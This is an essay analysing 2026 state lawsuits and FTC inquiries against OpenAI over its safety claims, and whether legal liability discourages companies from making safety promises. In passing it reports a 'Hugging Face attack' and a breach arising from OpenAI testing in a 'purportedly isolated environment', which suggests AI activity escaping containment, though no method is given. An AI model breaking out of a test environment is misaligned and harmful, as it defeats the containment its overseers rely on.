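Florida measures OpenAI against the company's own safety framework, which the state alleges required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. But OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium risk, so the state would have to show that the requirement applied or that the rating was wrong.

The ninth count quotes a more concrete claim, that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". OpenAI addressed it to parents, who could easily have relied on it, so Florida avoids California's difficulty over whether anyone cared about the statement. But the claim is harder to prove false, because "helps keep" is not a guarantee and OpenAI could show that its default settings block some dangerous material. Fraud also generally requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, but Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known".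 "Should have known" describes carelessness, which would support a weaker claim.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, arguing that the fourth count depended on federal law. Florida called the move "preposterous" and asked the federal judge to return the case to state court. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that the judge had not ruled after seven weeks, and that Altman was reserving the argument that Florida's courts have no authority over him personally. Florida filed its next motion in the state court in Highlands County on September 28, which suggests that the case had returned there.

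### Florida asks the court to act before trial

Florida's September motion seeks a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The injunction would stop OpenAI from marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, and require a warning each time a user logs in, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). It would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval.

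These requests match the two kinds of claim. A court that finds a statement deceptive will naturally order the company to correct or withdraw it. The court would need a stronger reason to stop the company from building models, and that reason would have to come from the claims based on harm. If Florida won only on deception, OpenAI might be able to comply by changing its advertisements and adding warnings, without making ChatGPT any safer.

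The motion also uses Altman's public statements. Five days earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that humans would keep control. Florida's lawyers wrote that if he was serious, OpenAI should agree to the order. Their argument is a form of accountability politics, but agreeing with a principle before the UN does not amount to accepting Florida's version of it.

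OpenAI responded partly with a new voluntary commitment. It had just paused training of its most capable models, and its spokesperson said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development* (2026). Florida wanted an independent party to make that judgment, but OpenAI's promise leaves it to the company.

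### Eight more states, then Texas

In August, fifteen states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, warning that the company might have violated consumer protection laws. They demanded that OpenAI preserve all records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories, refers to the "purportedly isolated environment" in which OpenAI ran its tests.

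Five of those states were among the eight that sued on October 14, each in its own courts. The eight were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on users, especially young people. The states allege that OpenAI violated consumer protection laws by misleading users about safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, according to a Reuters report carried by Report.az, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

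The deception claims challenge the company's general reputation as well as particular statements. Arizona alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing it was "a responsible actor" and ChatGPT was suitable for young people, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. "Responsible actor" is the state's summary, and no experiment or record could settle whether it is true. Arizona also cites ChatGPT's 13+ rating on Apple's App Store, a more definite claim, which it says represents to parents that the app contains only infrequent profanity, drug references, sexual content and violence. A court could compare that rating with what the chatbot tells teenagers.

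Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, uses similar language in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. He says the statements led people to trust ChatGPT more, which increased its use, its collection of personal information and its revenue. The states use this reasoning to argue that the statements were material, and it suits a consumer product better than it would suit California's claims about laboratory security.

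Other parts of the suits don't depend on OpenAI's safety promises. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska relies partly on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which regulates the design of online services used by children. The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they share human values. That demand would be hard to justify as a remedy for misleading advertisements.

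OpenAI responded that it had built protections for different ages and would keep improving them. "No system is perfect," its spokesperson said, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The remark is a reasonable defense against a negligence claim, but a state could use it to argue that an unqualified claim of safety was misleading.

Texas sued OpenAI under its own deceptive trade practices act later in October. OpenAI answered that rules should apply to "the entire AI industry - not just one company", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Deception law cannot easily set industry-wide rules, because it holds each company to its own statements. A design that a state calls deceptive at OpenAI could be lawful at a competitor that never advertised it as safe.

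### The FTC's demands to AI companies

The FTC has investigated more companies than the states have sued, but it has not yet made its charges public. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed demanding information from both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The demands reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

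The FTC had filed no complaint, so outsiders could not tell whether it would base its claims on promises, harm or both. The information it demanded could support either kind of claim. Investigators could compare what a company said about its safeguards with what it had in place to support a charge of deception. They could also use records of safety incidents to argue that a practice was unfair, which requires proof of harm but no promise. In 2024, EPIC had urged the FTC to pursue OpenAI on both grounds.

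Myrow notes that the investigation might take years. If it follows the pattern of the privacy cases, it will end in settlements that bind each company to specific safeguards and expose it to large penalties for breaking them.

### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

Lawyers could conclude from these suits that a company is legally safer publishing nothing, because a detailed safety framework can be used as evidence that the company broke its word. If enforcement leads companies to withdraw their commitments, the public will know less and campaigners will lose the standards they use to judge companies.

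Nike's reaction to a lawsuit supports this worry. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued the company under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that it had made false statements while defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. Nike blamed the ruling when it decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report. It settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a labor monitoring organization, so no court decided whether the statements were false. But campaigners and investors kept up their pressure, and in 2005 Nike published a new report and disclosed the names and addresses of more than 700 factories. The company had apparently decided that careful public statements were better than silence.

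Climate claims provide more recent evidence. In June 2024 Canada amended its competition law to require companies to substantiate environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of the country's largest oil sands companies, removed almost everything from its website and blamed the new law. The following year the government proposed weakening the provisions, partly because some companies were slowing their environmental efforts. It is unclear how much of value the public lost, because the deleted claims may have lacked good evidence, in which case the law was working as intended.

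Enforcement can also change a promise's wording. New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meat company JBS in 2024, alleging that it had no workable plan to reach its advertised target of net zero emissions by 2040. JBS settled in 2025 for $1.1 million and agreed to present net zero as a goal instead of a pledge. The new wording is more accurate for consumers but gives campaigners a weaker statement to quote.

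Promises that carry no liability have not served campaigners well either. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose climate targets were due in 2020. About 9 percent missed their targets, and another 31 percent dropped theirs from their reporting. The failures attracted almost no press coverage and had no noticeable effect on share prices. Companies in this sample could make promises freely because few people checked whether they kept them, and that is a poor reason to protect their freedom to make them.

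The history of privacy policies suggests that enforcement need not stop companies from making promises. In 1998, when the FTC began bringing cases, it found that only 14 percent of commercial websites disclosed anything about how they used personal information. Two years later, the figure was 88 percent. We can't credit the increase to enforcement, because companies were also trying to head off a law, but enforcement clearly did not deter them from making disclosures.

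But *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed about a million policies from more than two decades, found that their length had doubled and they had become harder to read. Companies have reasons besides liability to write long policies, such as new laws and more complicated uses of data. Still, a lawyer who wants to avoid a deception charge will add exceptions, and a safety framework written that way would be harder to use as a yardstick.

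AI companies have kept making promises so far. According to NPR, major developers signed a nonbinding agreement on responsible AI that the White House organized after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI made its promise about the training pause while Florida's suit was pending. Because AI companies have customers and governments to reassure, saying nothing about safety would hurt them more than it would hurt most firms. Their promises may become narrower, as the two separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for SB 53 suggest.

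The suits may discourage candor more than they discourage promises. Florida quotes OpenAI's admission, in a 2023 technical report, that its model might advise people on committing crimes. California cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as proof that the company could foresee one. The state also uses the 80 incidents OpenAI reported to it and the research the company published on its agents. A company reading these complaints could reasonably conclude that it should record less about its failures. Courts can reduce this danger by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly, but only a law that requires disclosure can stop companies from staying silent to protect themselves.
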